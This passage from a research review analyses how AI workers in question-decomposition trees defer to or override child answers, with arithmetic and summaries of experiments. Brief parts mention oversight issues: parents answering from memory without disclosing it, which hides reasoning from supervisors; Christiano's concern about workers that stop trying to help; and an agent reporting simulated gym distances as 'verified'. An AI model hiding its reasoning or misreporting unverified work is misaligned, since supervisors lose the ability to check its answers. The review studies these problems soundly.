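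Ought also chose the settings behind these figures after seeing the data. For each depth, it picked the pass mark and the way of combining ratings that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 80%. At depth 2, the chosen settings took almost the lowest rating for each step and failed the step if that rating was below 23%, so one very sceptical judge could make a whole tree fail. When Ought used the middle rating and a pass mark of 75% instead, accuracy at depth 2 fell to 55%. Settings chosen in advance would probably have done worse than those in the table.

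The results do not show that deeper trees were better. At depth 2 the method accepted ten true claims and one false one, compared with nine true and two false at depth 1. Some depth-2 judges also saw more text than any depth-1 judge, which could explain the small difference.

### Why judges accepted false claims

The judges leaned towards accepting claims. They rated true claims higher than false ones, but the average rating for most steps was above 50% even when the expert had deliberately written a false claim. They also disagreed widely about the same step. The sceptical settings worked best because one or two judges might be unconvinced by a false claim, even though the average judge was often persuaded.

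To study the mistakes, Ought used a more moderate setting, under which nine false claims passed and twelve true ones failed. In eight of the nine, judges missed that part of the claim had no support. One of these claims was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. Its subclaims covered the film's politics, its criticism of Chinese communism, its reception, and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading. None of them established that the political statement was what pleased the reviewer, who in fact admired the film's artistic treatment of history. The person writing rebuttals could use only quotes from the review, and no quote could show that this support was missing.

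Genuine quotes could also mislead. One false claim, that a film featured high-school activists, was supported by quotes in which the reviewer called the characters "rich kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, one of whom had graduated from college, but the evidence for this was spread through the review, so no short rebuttal could convey it. A parent that receives accurate snippets from its child can be misled in the same way, because it cannot see what the child left out.

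The true claims failed for other reasons. Mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and arguments contributed to eight of the twelve failures. In six, the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. For example, a review may make clear over a whole paragraph that a film is good without stating it in any one sentence, so a judge who sees only a few quotes may reasonably remain unconvinced.

### Why the film reviews do not measure deference

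The judges' generous ratings do not show that people defer to answers from below, because the design required these judges to treat subclaims as true even when they doubted them. Other judges decided whether the quotes supported each subclaim, and a fixed rule determined what happened if they thought the quotes did not. The person at the root therefore judged only the inference from the subclaims, not whether the subclaims were true.

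The judges also had no knowledge of their own to weigh against the subclaims, as their poor guesses at depth 0 show. Ought wanted this because it was testing whether people can evaluate an argument without seeing all of it. But it meant that judges had no right answer of their own to abandon and could not override a subclaim from memory. To observe deference, Ought would have had to let judges reject subclaims and include some claims that they could judge alone.

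Other features of the experiment limit how far its results apply even to inferences. Ought employees who knew the experiment's purpose wrote the claims and chose ones that suited small trees. Some judges rated several steps of the same tree, although Ought tried to avoid this and excluded judges who said they had seen too much.

*Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) announced the results. Ought planned larger trees and clearer instructions. In a later comment on the post, Wei Dai called the results not very conclusive and said he could find no newer update.

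### What people do when they see the subanswers

Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl (2022) did let people decide whether to believe an answer. In *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes*, they asked 50 people to predict whether a small language model, T5, had answered a question correctly. One such question was what year the band that sang "With or Without You" formed. Participants saw the question and the model's answer, 1976, sometimes with two subquestions, and sometimes with the model's answers to those subquestions as well. Here the subanswers would be "U2" for the band and "1976" for the year it formed.

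The researchers chose 100 questions, half of which T5 had answered correctly. Participants correctly judged 58.2% of its answers as right or wrong when they saw no subquestions, 56.6% when they saw subquestions without answers, and 63.5% when they saw subquestions with answers. In another test, with new participants and 60 of the questions, three automatic systems wrote the subquestions instead.

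The table splits these results into right and wrong answers. The figures are approximate, because they come from averages over participants.

| What participants saw besides the question and answer | Right answers believed | Wrong answers believed | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 67% | 16 |
| Good subquestions only | 79% | 66% | 13 |
| Good subquestions and subanswers | 82% | 55% | 27 |
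| Subquestions from ModularQA, with subanswers | 69% | 53% | 17 |
| Subquestions from DecompRC, with subanswers | 65% | 49% | 15 |
| Subquestions from ONUS, with subanswers | 54% | 48% | 6 |

Good subanswers helped people reject wrong answers and hardly affected their trust in right ones. Subanswers were useful because T5's were correct about 85% of the time when its main answer was right, but only 64% of the time when its main answer was wrong. A strange subanswer, or one that did not lead to the main answer, therefore suggested that the main answer might be wrong.

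Subquestions from the automatic systems made people more suspicious of answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. ONUS, for example, could generate a subquestion about the French name of "the war" before one about which war it was. Participants who saw its subquestions and T5's replies rejected many more wrong answers than those who saw nothing extra, but they also rejected nearly half of the right ones. Measuring only how often people caught errors would make ONUS seem helpful.

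In this experiment, T5 answered the main question directly, and Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl then asked it the subquestions separately to test its knowledge, so the subanswers were not child answers in the full sense. The participants also judged the model's answer instead of writing their own. They were like someone reading a tree's output, who must decide whether to believe the root answer and can see the answers one level below it.

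### People compared with models

People seem to accept answers most readily when they have none of their own. Ought's judges usually rated false claims as more likely true than not, and readers who saw only T5's answers believed two thirds of the wrong ones. People who had already made an estimate moved it only 39% of the way towards an adviser's. Gemma, too, changed its answer much more often when its first answer was hidden.

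But people and models may differ when they have relevant knowledge and no draft answer. In Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's second experiment, people who knew which food they were judging but had not written down an estimate used others' estimates as poorly as people who had. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, it still had its trained knowledge but usually followed opposing advice. Deleting a parent's draft may therefore reduce resistance to advice more in a model than in a person. The evidence is thin because the experiments used very different tasks and tested only one small model.

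People and models can both check what they are given and miss what is absent. Ought's judges read the subclaims about the Chinese film and did not notice that one was missing. Many of the models in Gurram's experiment used a result for the wrong city without repeating their request. People and models can also fail to use evidence they have. Brehmer and Hagafors' leaders did not go back to it, and Gong and colleagues' models sometimes quoted the relevant passage and then followed the sender's wrong answer.

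Human leaders and models differ more clearly in how much chance they had to learn about their advisers. The leaders of human teams made dozens of decisions with the same subordinates and found out each time how well they had done. In most of the experiments above, the models received advice from each adviser only once, usually with no record of its past accuracy. If leaders weight their staff's advice better than models weight other models' messages, this could be due to practice with feedback rather than better judgement.

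No experiment appears to have given people and models the same tree with the same right and wrong child answers. Ought published all its claim trees and ratings, so a researcher could ask a model to rate the same 207 steps. That would compare how people and models judge inferences, but a model may have read Ebert's reviews in training, while Ought's judges did not know them. The naval task avoids this problem because its aircraft and rules are invented, but that also means neither people nor models have prior knowledge to weigh against the answers they receive. A test of deference would need questions that people and models can answer from memory, and get right about equally often when working alone.

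## What does deferring or overriding do to the accuracy of a whole tree?

A parent's answer usually becomes a child answer for the worker above it, so a habit of deferring or overriding that does little harm in one exchange can do a lot over several levels. No experiment appears to have measured this in a deep tree whose workers also draw on their own knowledge. Simple arithmetic can predict the effect, and two 2026 studies that planted errors in groups of models allow a partial test of the prediction.

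### One answer passed up a chain

Suppose a single answer passes up through several workers, each of which has its own opinion on the same question. Let s be each worker's solo accuracy, a its harmful adoption rate and c its helpful correction rate. Let A(k) be the probability that the answer is right after k levels, so A(0) is the accuracy of the leaf. A worker ends up with the right answer in three cases:

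- it and its child are both right, with probability sA(k);
- it is wrong, its child is right and it accepts the child's answer, with probability (1 − s)cA(k);
- it is right, its child is wrong and it keeps its own answer, with probability s(1 − a)(1 − A(k)).

Adding these gives

A(k + 1) = s(1 − a) + A(k)[sa + (1 − s)c]

This hypothetical example assumes that the workers' errors are independent, that a and c are the same at every level, and that two wrong answers never produce a right one.

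If workers always defer, a and c are both 1, so the bracket equals 1 and accuracy never changes, leaving the root exactly as accurate as the leaf. If they always override, a and c are both 0 and accuracy is s, whatever the leaf returns. The tree then does no better than asking the root worker directly, and it takes more work.

If workers accept right and wrong answers equally often (a = c) but don't accept everything, accuracy moves towards s, and each level multiplies the remaining gap by a. Accuracy approaches s faster when workers accept 30% of answers than when they accept 95%. Making workers more deferential without making them more selective therefore only slows the loss of the leaf's information.

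Selective workers do better. With s = 0.6, a = 0.3 and c = 0.8, the formula becomes A(k + 1) = 0.42 + 0.5A(k). If the leaf is right 60% of the time, the accuracy rises to 72%, 78% and 81%, and converges to 84%. In general, the odds that the answer is right converge to

[s/(1 − s)] × [(1 − a)/(1 − c)]

The fraction on the right is how often a worker keeps a right answer when its child is wrong, divided by how often it keeps a wrong answer when its child is right. Here it is 0.7/0.2, or 3.5, so the odds are 1.5 × 3.5 = 5.25, which is an accuracy of 84%. The same workers would lower the accuracy of a leaf that was right 95% of the time to 84%. A level of workers raises accuracy only if the answers reaching it are less accurate than this limit.

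The table starts from a leaf that is right 90% of the time, with workers above it that have a solo accuracy of 60%.

| Harmful adoption rate (a) | Helpful correction rate (c) | After 1 level | After 3 levels | After 10 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 70% | 70% | 81% | 70% | 61% |
| 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 0% | 50% | 78% | 75% | 75% |
| 30% | 80% | 87% | 85% | 84% |
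| 50% | 100% | 93% | 97% | 99.7% |

The workers in the bottom three rows all have a discrimination of 50 percentage points, but the more deferential ones do better because, when most returned answers are right, a worker has many more chances to reject a right answer than to catch a wrong one. The level of deference therefore matters, but only discrimination can raise the accuracy of a long chain above s. If c is lower than a, the chain's accuracy ends below s. With the average rates that Qu and colleagues measured for unanimous peers (a = 62.9%, c = 51.5%) and a solo accuracy of 60%, it would end at 53%.

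### When every level has the same gaps

The independence assumption makes these results look better than they should. It implies that when one worker doesn't know the answer, the worker above it still has a 60% chance of knowing it. This might be roughly true of a tree of people with different backgrounds, but many automated trees use the same model at every level.

Suppose instead that all the workers above the leaf know the same 60% of questions and are wrong about the same 40%. The leaf has read a source and is right on 90% of both groups. On the questions the workers know, each level removes 70% of the remaining errors, so almost none survive. On the others, each level keeps only 80% of the right answers it receives, and no worker knows the right answer, so a lost one is never restored. A right answer from the leaf therefore has a 33% chance of surviving five levels.

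| Levels above the leaf | Accuracy if each worker has separate gaps | Accuracy if all workers have the same gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 87% |
| 3 | 85% | 78% |
| 5 | 84% | 72% |
| 10 | 84% | 64% |

The accuracy in the right-hand column falls towards 60%, which the model could have achieved without a tree. The model's discrimination is the same in both columns. Always deferring would have kept accuracy at the leaf's 90%. A real tree probably falls between the two columns, because a model's answers vary somewhat with the prompt.

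Deference preserves the leaf's accuracy only if each parent passes on what it receives. In *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, Rong He (2026) examined 550 cases where a research agent's search returned exactly one result, and found that the agent's next message mentioned that result 57% of the time. If every summary in a tree lost as much, adding one level of summaries would leave 57% of the findings that a single agent would have kept, and adding two would leave 33%. These figures probably exaggerate the loss, since an agent may have good reason to ignore an irrelevant result, and none of the 550 messages was a parent's summary of a child's report. But they point to a problem that the formula for the chain leaves out, because a parent can't accept or reject a fact it never receives.

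### Many branches

Unlike a chain, which carries one answer, a tree combines many. If each worker asks four subquestions and there are three levels of questions below the root, the tree has 64 leaves. Suppose each leaf is right 95% of the time, errors are independent, and the root is right only if every leaf is. The probability that all 64 leaves are right is 0.95^64, or about 4%.

Most questions are less fragile than this, because some subquestions turn out not to matter, as "What is creatine?" probably did not, and errors can cancel in a yes-or-no comparison. But the calculation shows why full deference, which does no harm in a chain, can greatly reduce accuracy in a wide tree. Although no single step loses accuracy, the chance that at least one leaf is wrong grows with the number of leaves.

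Overriding returned answers from memory can make a tree less accurate. If the workers in the earlier example (s = 0.6, a = 0.3, c = 0.8) each reviewed one leaf's answer, they would lower its accuracy from 95% to 89.5%, and the chance that all 64 answers were right would fall from 4% to 0.08%. To raise the leaves' accuracy above 95%, a worker with a solo accuracy of 60% would need its rate of keeping its own right answer when the returned one is wrong to be more than 12.7 times its rate of keeping its own wrong answer when the returned one is right. With a harmful adoption rate of 30%, it would have to accept about 95% of the right answers returned on questions it would get wrong alone.

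A parent can make the whole tree more accurate by putting each leaf question to several children and taking the majority answer. With three independent children per question, the error on a yes-or-no question falls from 5% to 0.7%, and the chance that all 64 answers are right rises from 4% to 63%. With five, that chance is 93%. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* uses a vote that needs fewer samples, which keeps sampling answers until one of them leads by a set number of votes. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If each sample is right 95% of the time and there is one possible wrong answer, a lead of three votes is enough for at least a 90% chance of getting all 64 steps right, and a lead of six is enough for the same chance over a million steps.

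These gains depend on the children making different mistakes. Suppose half of the 5% error comes from questions that every child gets wrong. A majority vote of three children is then still wrong 2.7% of the time, and all 64 answers are right only 17% of the time. Asking more children cannot raise that figure above 20%, because they all get the same 2.5% of questions wrong.

### Checking an answer and asking again

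A parent can also check each answer and repeat the question if the check fails. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse a process with N steps that keeps the first result to pass a check at each step, and gives up if none passes within a fixed number of attempts. All N accepted results must be right. To guarantee this with probability 1 − δ, even when no later step can repair a mistake, the share of wrong results among the accepted ones must be below

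1 − (1 − δ)^(1/N)

For 64 steps and a 90% chance of success, this share is 0.16%, or about one in 600. More attempts make the process less likely to stop without a result, but they don't lower the share, because a wrong result has the same chance of passing on each attempt.

The earlier check, which passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, reduces a 5% error rate among leaves to 1.7% among accepted answers, so all 64 are right 33% of the time. For all 64 to be right 90% of the time, the check would have to pass fewer than 3% of wrong answers. The calculation also assumes that each new attempt is independent, but a child with a fixed misconception will return the same wrong answer until the check accepts it.

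### Von Neumann's limit

Parents make mistakes too, even when all they have to do is count votes. The mathematician John von Neumann examined the equivalent problem for machines in 1952, and asked how to build a reliable computer out of unreliable parts. In the lectures published as *Probabilistic Logics*, he considered a part that takes the majority of three yes-or-no inputs but reverses the result with probability ε. If the inputs are each wrong with probability η, independently, the output is wrong with probability

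ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

This output goes into another such part, and so on. If ε is below 1/6, the error settles at a stable level, provided it began below 50%. If ε is 1/6 or more, each layer brings the error closer to 50%, until the output is unrelated to the input.

| How often each part reverses its result (ε) | Error after many layers |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 5.9% |
| 8% | 11% |
| 15% | 31% |
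| 16.7% or more | 50% |

In a tree, ε covers anything that makes a parent return the opposite of what most of its children reported, such as a misreading or an unjustified override. If each parent trusted a mistaken memory and returned the wrong answer more than one time in six after receiving three right ones, the tree would be past the limit, and adding more levels would make it less accurate. An override that corrects a wrong majority does not count towards ε, but von Neumann's parts have no knowledge of their own, so they could never make one.

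The limit of 1/6 applies when three inputs answer the same question. When they answer different questions and all the answers matter, von Neumann's general bound on the error is ε + 3η, which grows with every layer. A decomposition tree needs both kinds of step, since some workers compare repeated answers and others combine different ones. Von Neumann's first design that alternated the two kinds of step tolerated an ε of only 0.73%. It also roughly tripled the number of parts with each added layer, and he called it impractical.

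Later work relaxed these conditions. In *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise*, Tan, Ho and Chuang (2023) list results showing that suitable parts can carry out full computations at any ε up to 1/6, and that a majority of five inputs raises the limit to 23% and a majority of seven to 27%. They also proved that a spare symbol for signalling errors can raise the limit for parts with two inputs, from about 9% with only yes and no to 1/6. The comparison slightly favours the extra symbol, because in their model half of the faults in a yes or a no turn it into the error signal, which is easy to spot. The result still supports returning a question mark when a check fails, as Christiano and colleagues' hand-written expert does, because a parent that can report "these answers conflict" passes on information that would be lost if it had to choose an answer.

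### Reliability amplification

Christiano proposed a similar use of redundancy for trees of AI workers and called it reliability amplification. He was more concerned with a worker that occasionally stops trying to help than with factual mistakes. If ten workers contribute to a decision, each has a 1% chance of failing this way, and one failure spoils the result, then about 10% of decisions go wrong. Building larger trees out of such decisions would soon make failure almost certain.

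In his scheme, three workers discuss a decision and each proposes an action. Each then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. If each worker independently fails 1% of the time, at least two of the three fail only 0.03% of the time. When only one fails, the outcome depends on whether the other two recognise each other's proposals as good.

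Voting between Laika and Albert II is simple because all correct answers are the same. But two workers who design a bus network will almost never produce the same one, even if both designs are good. Christiano gives the example of a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each worker picks at random. If workers with good answers cannot tell that other good answers are good, no vote can push the failure rate below 1%. The scheme also requires workers of similar ability, since one very capable worker with bad intentions could persuade the other two, and it requires failures to be rare on every question, since a vote cannot fix a mistake that most workers share.

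### The case for deferring

A parent often knows less than its children about the subquestions it asks. If the parents' solo accuracy is 20%, then even with a = 0.3 and c = 0.8, the accuracy of a leaf's answer falls from 90% to 77% after one level and 68% after two. Always deferring would keep it at 90%. Parents who followed the rule for a single disagreement would rarely override here, but this assumes they know how little they know.

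Another argument concerns oversight, since people can check a tree by reading its steps only if the root answer depends on those steps. If parents answer from memory without saying so, a supervisor could approve every subanswer and still not learn where the final answer came from. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested how far a model's answers depend on its visible steps, using 1,200 multiple-choice questions and a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3. In one condition, the model reasoned step by step in a single text (chain of thought). In another, called factored decomposition, it answered each subquestion in a separate context and then answered the main question from the subanswers.

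| Measure | Chain of thought | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a mistake in one step | 9.6% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer (percentage points) | 21.3 | 9.2 |

To measure the effect of a mistake, Radhakrishnan and colleagues had the model corrupt one step, rewrite the steps after it, and answer again. Answers changed three and a half times as often with factored decomposition, so they depended more on the steps. This dependence helps a supervisor who reads the steps, but it puts accuracy at risk because a mistake that changes the answer will often make a right one wrong. A parent that ignored its children would score zero on this measure, but their errors would not affect its answer.

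The result for suggested answers has a different explanation. The workers on the subquestions never saw the user's suggestion, so it could not bias them. It could affect only the steps that involved the original question, and accuracy still fell by 9.2 points. This supports keeping workers separate, whether or not the parent defers.

Critics of deference can point out that a parent can flag the conflict when it overrides an answer, which gives a supervisor a visible step to check. But Luo and colleagues found that models often leave such flags out, so a designer cannot rely on them.

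A last reason to defer applies to training. In iterated amplification, the model learns to imitate the tree's answers. If every parent overrides the answers it receives, the tree's answers are no better than the model's own, and the model learns nothing by imitating them.

### The case for overriding

A wrong leaf answer reaches the root only if every worker in between accepts it. If those workers know the right answer and each accepts the wrong one 30% of the time, it gets through three levels only 2.7% of the time. If they always defer, it gets through every time.

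The 2.7% is too low, because the errors that survive one level tend to be the believable ones. Suppose half of the errors are absurd, and no worker accepts them, while the other half are plausible, and 60% of workers accept them. The average acceptance rate at the bottom level is still 30%, but only plausible errors reach the next level, so workers nearer the root face the errors they are worst at catching. After three levels, 10.8% of the original errors remain, four times the simple estimate.

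A tree's accuracy also depends on whether workers act on evidence of an error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of six systems in which several models work together. In 68 of them (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 41 of those, the contrary evidence was in a model's input and no model mentioned it. In another 19, a model acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One model assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. The models tried to respond to problems in 34 runs, usually by making a new plan, but never fully removed the error.

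Wang and colleagues looked only at failed runs, so their study cannot show how often models catch errors. A run in which the model caught the error in time would probably have succeeded. A language model also classified the failures, and its labels were not checked against human ones. The study does show that many failures happen even though evidence against the error is already present. Defenders of overriding can take this as support, since a more sceptical worker might have used that evidence, though it would then be relying on the evidence in front of it rather than on its own memory.

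Parents can also mix the two policies, overriding freely near the leaves and deferring near the root, or the reverse. The arithmetic gives no general reason to prefer either arrangement, because the better choice depends on where in the tree the workers' own knowledge is more accurate than the answers they receive.

### What happened when researchers planted errors

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a false statement in six popular software frameworks for teams of models and counted how many models relied on it. The statement, a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source, entered through the first model's instructions. In five of the six frameworks, every model eventually adopted it, even in some teams with a designated reviewer.

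They fitted the spread with a model much like the chain above. In each round, a model that reads a message containing the error adopts it with probability β, and a model that has already adopted the error drops it with probability δ. In chains of models, β was 0.92 and δ was 0.005. In the other arrangements, β ranged from 0.37 to 0.85 and δ was never above 0.025, so models almost never dropped the error once they had adopted it.

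This resembles a tree whose workers always defer, but the models had no knowledge of their own about the data source, so s in the chain formula was close to zero and no worker could have corrected the error. The experiment shows how an unfamiliar error spreads, but it doesn't show that models would give up something they knew.

Xie and colleagues found that in two frameworks where a supervisor directs several workers, an error that started with the supervisor reached every model. An error that started with one worker reached only 9.7% of the models in one framework and 15.9% in the other, probably including the worker itself. So supervisors seldom spread one worker's error to the rest of the team. A false belief at the top of a tree may be more dangerous, because the parent can build it into the questions it sends down, and the children will then answer as if it were true. The study counted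 how many models adopted the error, not how many final answers were wrong, so a supervisor could also have used a worker's error in its answer without passing it on.

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) directly measured the accuracy of teams built from three Qwen models in six arrangements, including a hierarchy. They gave the teams questions from HotpotQA and changed a fact in the material. Average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the Qwen model, when every model that read the shared input saw the altered fact, but by only about 2 to 4 points when one model in the team saw it. The largest Qwen model was the most accurate without the error, but it lost 21 to 33 points when the whole team saw the error.

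This pattern matches what the arithmetic for shared errors predicts. Other workers can correct or outvote one that has misread something, but neither voting nor override helps much when they have all read the same false statement. Part of the larger drop has a simpler cause, which is that no model was given the true version when the whole team saw the altered fact. A single model working alone would also have been less accurate.

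Yu and colleagues also tested whether measurements of individual workers can predict what happens to a whole team, as the chain formula assumes. For each role, they measured how much a planted error changed the model's input and how much that change affected its output. They then combined these effects along the paths that messages took to predict how strongly errors would spread in each condition. The predictions ranked the conditions well, with an average rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 is a perfect ranking. A formula that related the planted error directly to the final output, leaving out the individual workers, had a correlation of 0.47.

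The predicted sizes were much less accurate. They were off by an average of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly better than the cruder formula's 0.25 to 0.26. In a wider test on ten subjects, the average error was 0.02 for questions about DNA and 0.39 for questions about photosynthesis, although the rankings were good for both. The predictions also concern how much the content of the messages changed, as judged by a language model, not whether the final answer was right. A designer could use such measurements to choose between two trees, but not to predict how accurate either would be.

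## What makes a worker better at telling good child answers from bad ones?

Making a worker more sceptical is easy, but a sceptical worker also rejects more right answers. A remedy makes the worker better at telling right answers from wrong ones only if it reduces the rate at which wrong child answers mislead the worker by more than it reduces the rate at which right ones correct it. Even then, the remedy may lower the tree's accuracy if most child answers are right.

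### Removing messages that are probably wrong

A system can delete a wrong answer before the parent reads it. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* tested this on questions the sender got wrong, with GPT-4o mini as both sender and receiver. Removing the message raised the receiver's accuracy by 10.9 percentage points on the database questions and 6.7 on MuSiQue. The gain on 2WikiMultihopQA was 1.7 points, but the sender made only 16 mistakes there. The gains are modest because a receiver without a message still has to find the answer itself.

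On questions the sender had got right, removing its messages lowered the receiver's score by 20.7 points on the database questions and 25.4 on 2WikiMultihopQA. The receiver, GPT-4o mini, could answer only 67 of the 120 2WikiMultihopQA questions alone, while the sender was right on 104, so deleting every message removed many correct answers that the receiver could not have found itself.

A system therefore needs a detector that flags suspicious messages and leaves the rest alone. Let q be the detector's precision, the share of flagged messages that really are wrong. If removal gains G points on wrong messages and loses L points on right ones, its average effect on a flagged message is qG − (1 − q)L. This is positive only if

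q > L / (L + G)

For the database questions the break-even precision is 20.7/(20.7 + 10.9), or 66%. For 2WikiMultihopQA it is 25.4/(25.4 + 1.7), or 94%. The second figure is fragile because it depends on those 16 mistakes. If the true gain were 10 points instead of 1.7, the break-even precision would be 72%.

Gong and colleagues also tried a real detector, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read each message alongside the receiver's evidence.

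| Questions | Break-even precision | Detector's precision | Accuracy with all messages | Accuracy with flagged messages removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 66% | 92% | 40.0% | 46.0% |
| MuSiQue | 74% | 81% | 53.9% | 55.3% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 94% | 35% | 74.2% | 73.0% |

Accuracy rose where precision was above break-even and fell where it was below, as the formula predicts, but the changes are small enough to be noise.

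The detector was only slightly worse at recognising correct messages on 2WikiMultihopQA, where it wrongly flagged 13 of 104, than on the database questions, where it wrongly flagged 5 of 58. But 2WikiMultihopQA had far fewer wrong messages to find, so the 13 false alarms outnumbered the 7 real errors the detector caught. It is therefore harder to build a useful detector when the children make fewer errors.

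### A different reader or an exact warning

Giving the question to another model without the message worked better than only removing the message. On questions the sender had got wrong, it added a further 10.9 points for the database questions, 24.1 for MuSiQue and 22.3 for 2WikiMultihopQA. Much of this gain came from using stronger models. Among eight replacements tested on the database questions, their accuracy without any message explained 77% of the variation in how much they recovered. A designer with a stronger model available might do better to make it the parent from the start.

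Strength explained only part of the difference. GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate alone as GPT-4o mini (44.0% against 43.3%), but it recovered 17.4 points, compared with 10.9 for GPT-4o mini. This is probably because the sender was also GPT-4o mini, so the original receiver tended to miss the same questions. On the database questions, replacement receivers from the same developer did about as well as those from other developers.

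Gong and colleagues also left the wrong message in place and added a warning. Telling the receiver exactly which evidence the answer conflicted with helped most. A general note that the message might contain errors helped less, and a warning about an invented conflict did not help. The researchers knew where the errors were when they wrote these warnings. A working system would have to find the errors first, which is most of the difficulty.

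### Comparing the probabilities of two answers

Wu and colleagues tried a method that needs no detector. The model answers once from memory and once with the passage, and the system keeps the answer to which the model assigned the higher average probability per token (a word or part of a word).

This comparison favours the passage, because models give high probabilities to nearly all answers they write with a passage in view. Wu and colleagues therefore also compared percentiles. Suppose the answer from memory has a probability of 0.85, higher than 80% of the model's other answers from memory, and the answer from the passage has a probability of 0.95, higher than only 40% of its other answers from passages. The percentile method keeps the answer from memory.

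The table shows the resulting discrimination in percentage points, calculated from the accuracies that Wu and colleagues report.

| Model | No correction | Raw probabilities | Percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23 | 39 | 51 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8 | 19 | 40 |
| Llama 3 | 0 | 11 | 30 |

With percentiles, GPT-4o adopted a wrong passage's answer on about 21% of the questions it could answer correctly alone, down from 61%. It kept its own wrong answer over a right passage's 17% of the time, up from 4%. Simply favoring its own answers more often would not have made it as accurate. When Wu and colleagues replaced its answers at random with ones it gave from memory, until it rejected as many right passages for wrong answers of its own, its accuracy was 57.5%, compared with 75.4% with percentiles.

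The method requires a second run and access to the model's probabilities, which some companies do not provide. The percentile version also needs a collection of earlier answers for comparison. In a tree, these answers should come from similar subquestions, since a model's probabilities may mean something different for drug doses than for place names.

### Asking a model to weigh the two sources

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, use the term "situated faithfulness" for a model's ability to answer correctly whether the text it is given is right or wrong. They tested each question once with a right passage and once with a wrong one, then averaged the two accuracies. Some of the wrong passages were real Reddit posts with factual mistakes. The best possible score is halfway between the model's accuracy without a passage and 100%, because a wrong passage cannot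 help with a question the model can't already answer.

For GPT-4o mini, that ceiling was 79.5%. It scored 51.7% with an ordinary prompt and 69.5% when it first produced one answer from memory and another from the passage, then reasoned about which to trust. It scored 68.9% when the prompt instead warned that the passage might be wrong and put the question before the passage. That gain is much larger than the gains from general warnings in Gong and colleagues' experiments, possibly in part because the new prompt dropped the ordinary prompt's instruction to use the passage.

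Llama 3 8B, a weaker model, gained only 2.5 points from reasoning about the two answers. It did better when it followed a fixed rule and kept its own answer whenever its confidence passed a threshold, which raised its score from 51.0% to 58.7%. This fixed rule is the rule for a single disagreement, with the same r for every passage.

### Training the judgement

Huang and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B to reason better. When the model's own answer was wrong, they gave it a correct passage and had it explain why the passage was correct. They also told it, falsely, that the passage was wrong and had it argue for its own answer. They trained it to prefer the first argument to the second. When its own answer was right and the passage was wrong, they trained it to prefer the argument for its own answer.

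One question was which city had Richard Daley as mayor for 21 years, and the passage named Philadelphia. Before training, the model recalled that Daley had been mayor of Chicago from 1955 to 1976, but it still answered "Philadelphia". After training, it answered "Chicago".

Training raised the model's overall score to 62.4%. Averaged over the six sets of questions, its accuracy with wrong passages rose from 10% under the ordinary prompt to 42%, while its accuracy with right passages fell from 92% to 82%. Based on these averages, the training improves accuracy only if fewer than about 77% of passages are right, so it would make a parent less accurate if its children were right 90% of the time.

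*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) later reduced this drawback using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers. During training, the model answers both with the passage in view, as is usual, and without it, from memory. If an answer from memory earns a good reward, training makes the model more likely to give that answer when the passage is present.

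The table compares the two kinds of training for Qwen 2.5 7B on questions with several conflicting facts and on questions with a single fact each.

| Questions and training | Stayed right against a wrong passage | Corrected by a right passage | Discrimination (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several facts, ordinary | 46.5% | 72.2% | 19 |
| Several facts, with remembered answers | 79.6% | 69.1% | 49 |
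| One fact, ordinary | 62.5% | 72.0% | 35 |
| One fact, with remembered answers | 66.0% | 73.1% | 39 |

Results on the first set improved greatly while helpful corrections fell by only three points, but results on the second set hardly changed. The false passages in training and testing also came from the same benchmark, so the model may partly have learned to recognise their style. It did improve on question sets it had not trained on, where the passages mixed useful and irrelevant text.

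Practising with remembered answers may matter because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model already shows sometimes. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied this with small models in a text game where a key usually opens a chest, but occasionally the lock has changed and only a hammer works. One failure with the key is weak evidence that the lock has changed, but after two failures the hammer is usually the better choice.

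Before reinforcement learning, the models tried the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. These rates were close to the actual probabilities that the lock had changed. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 10% and 77%. Rewarding only success moved the models towards a clear threshold, which the rule for a single disagreement also requires.

This worked only if the models tried the hammer often enough to begin with. When the switch appeared in at most 1 of 232 such decisions in the games they first learned from, none of 90 training runs learned it, and the switch became even rarer. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs at the 1-in-232 level learned it. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict the outcome by counting the groups of practice attempts in which at least one attempt switched and won. A run with about 35 such groups had an even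 chance of learning the switch.

The game is far simpler than a decomposition tree, and its models had to learn to abandon their knowledge rather than keep it. But the same limit should apply to a parent that almost never overrides its children, because successful overrides would be rare in training.

### Learning from a track record

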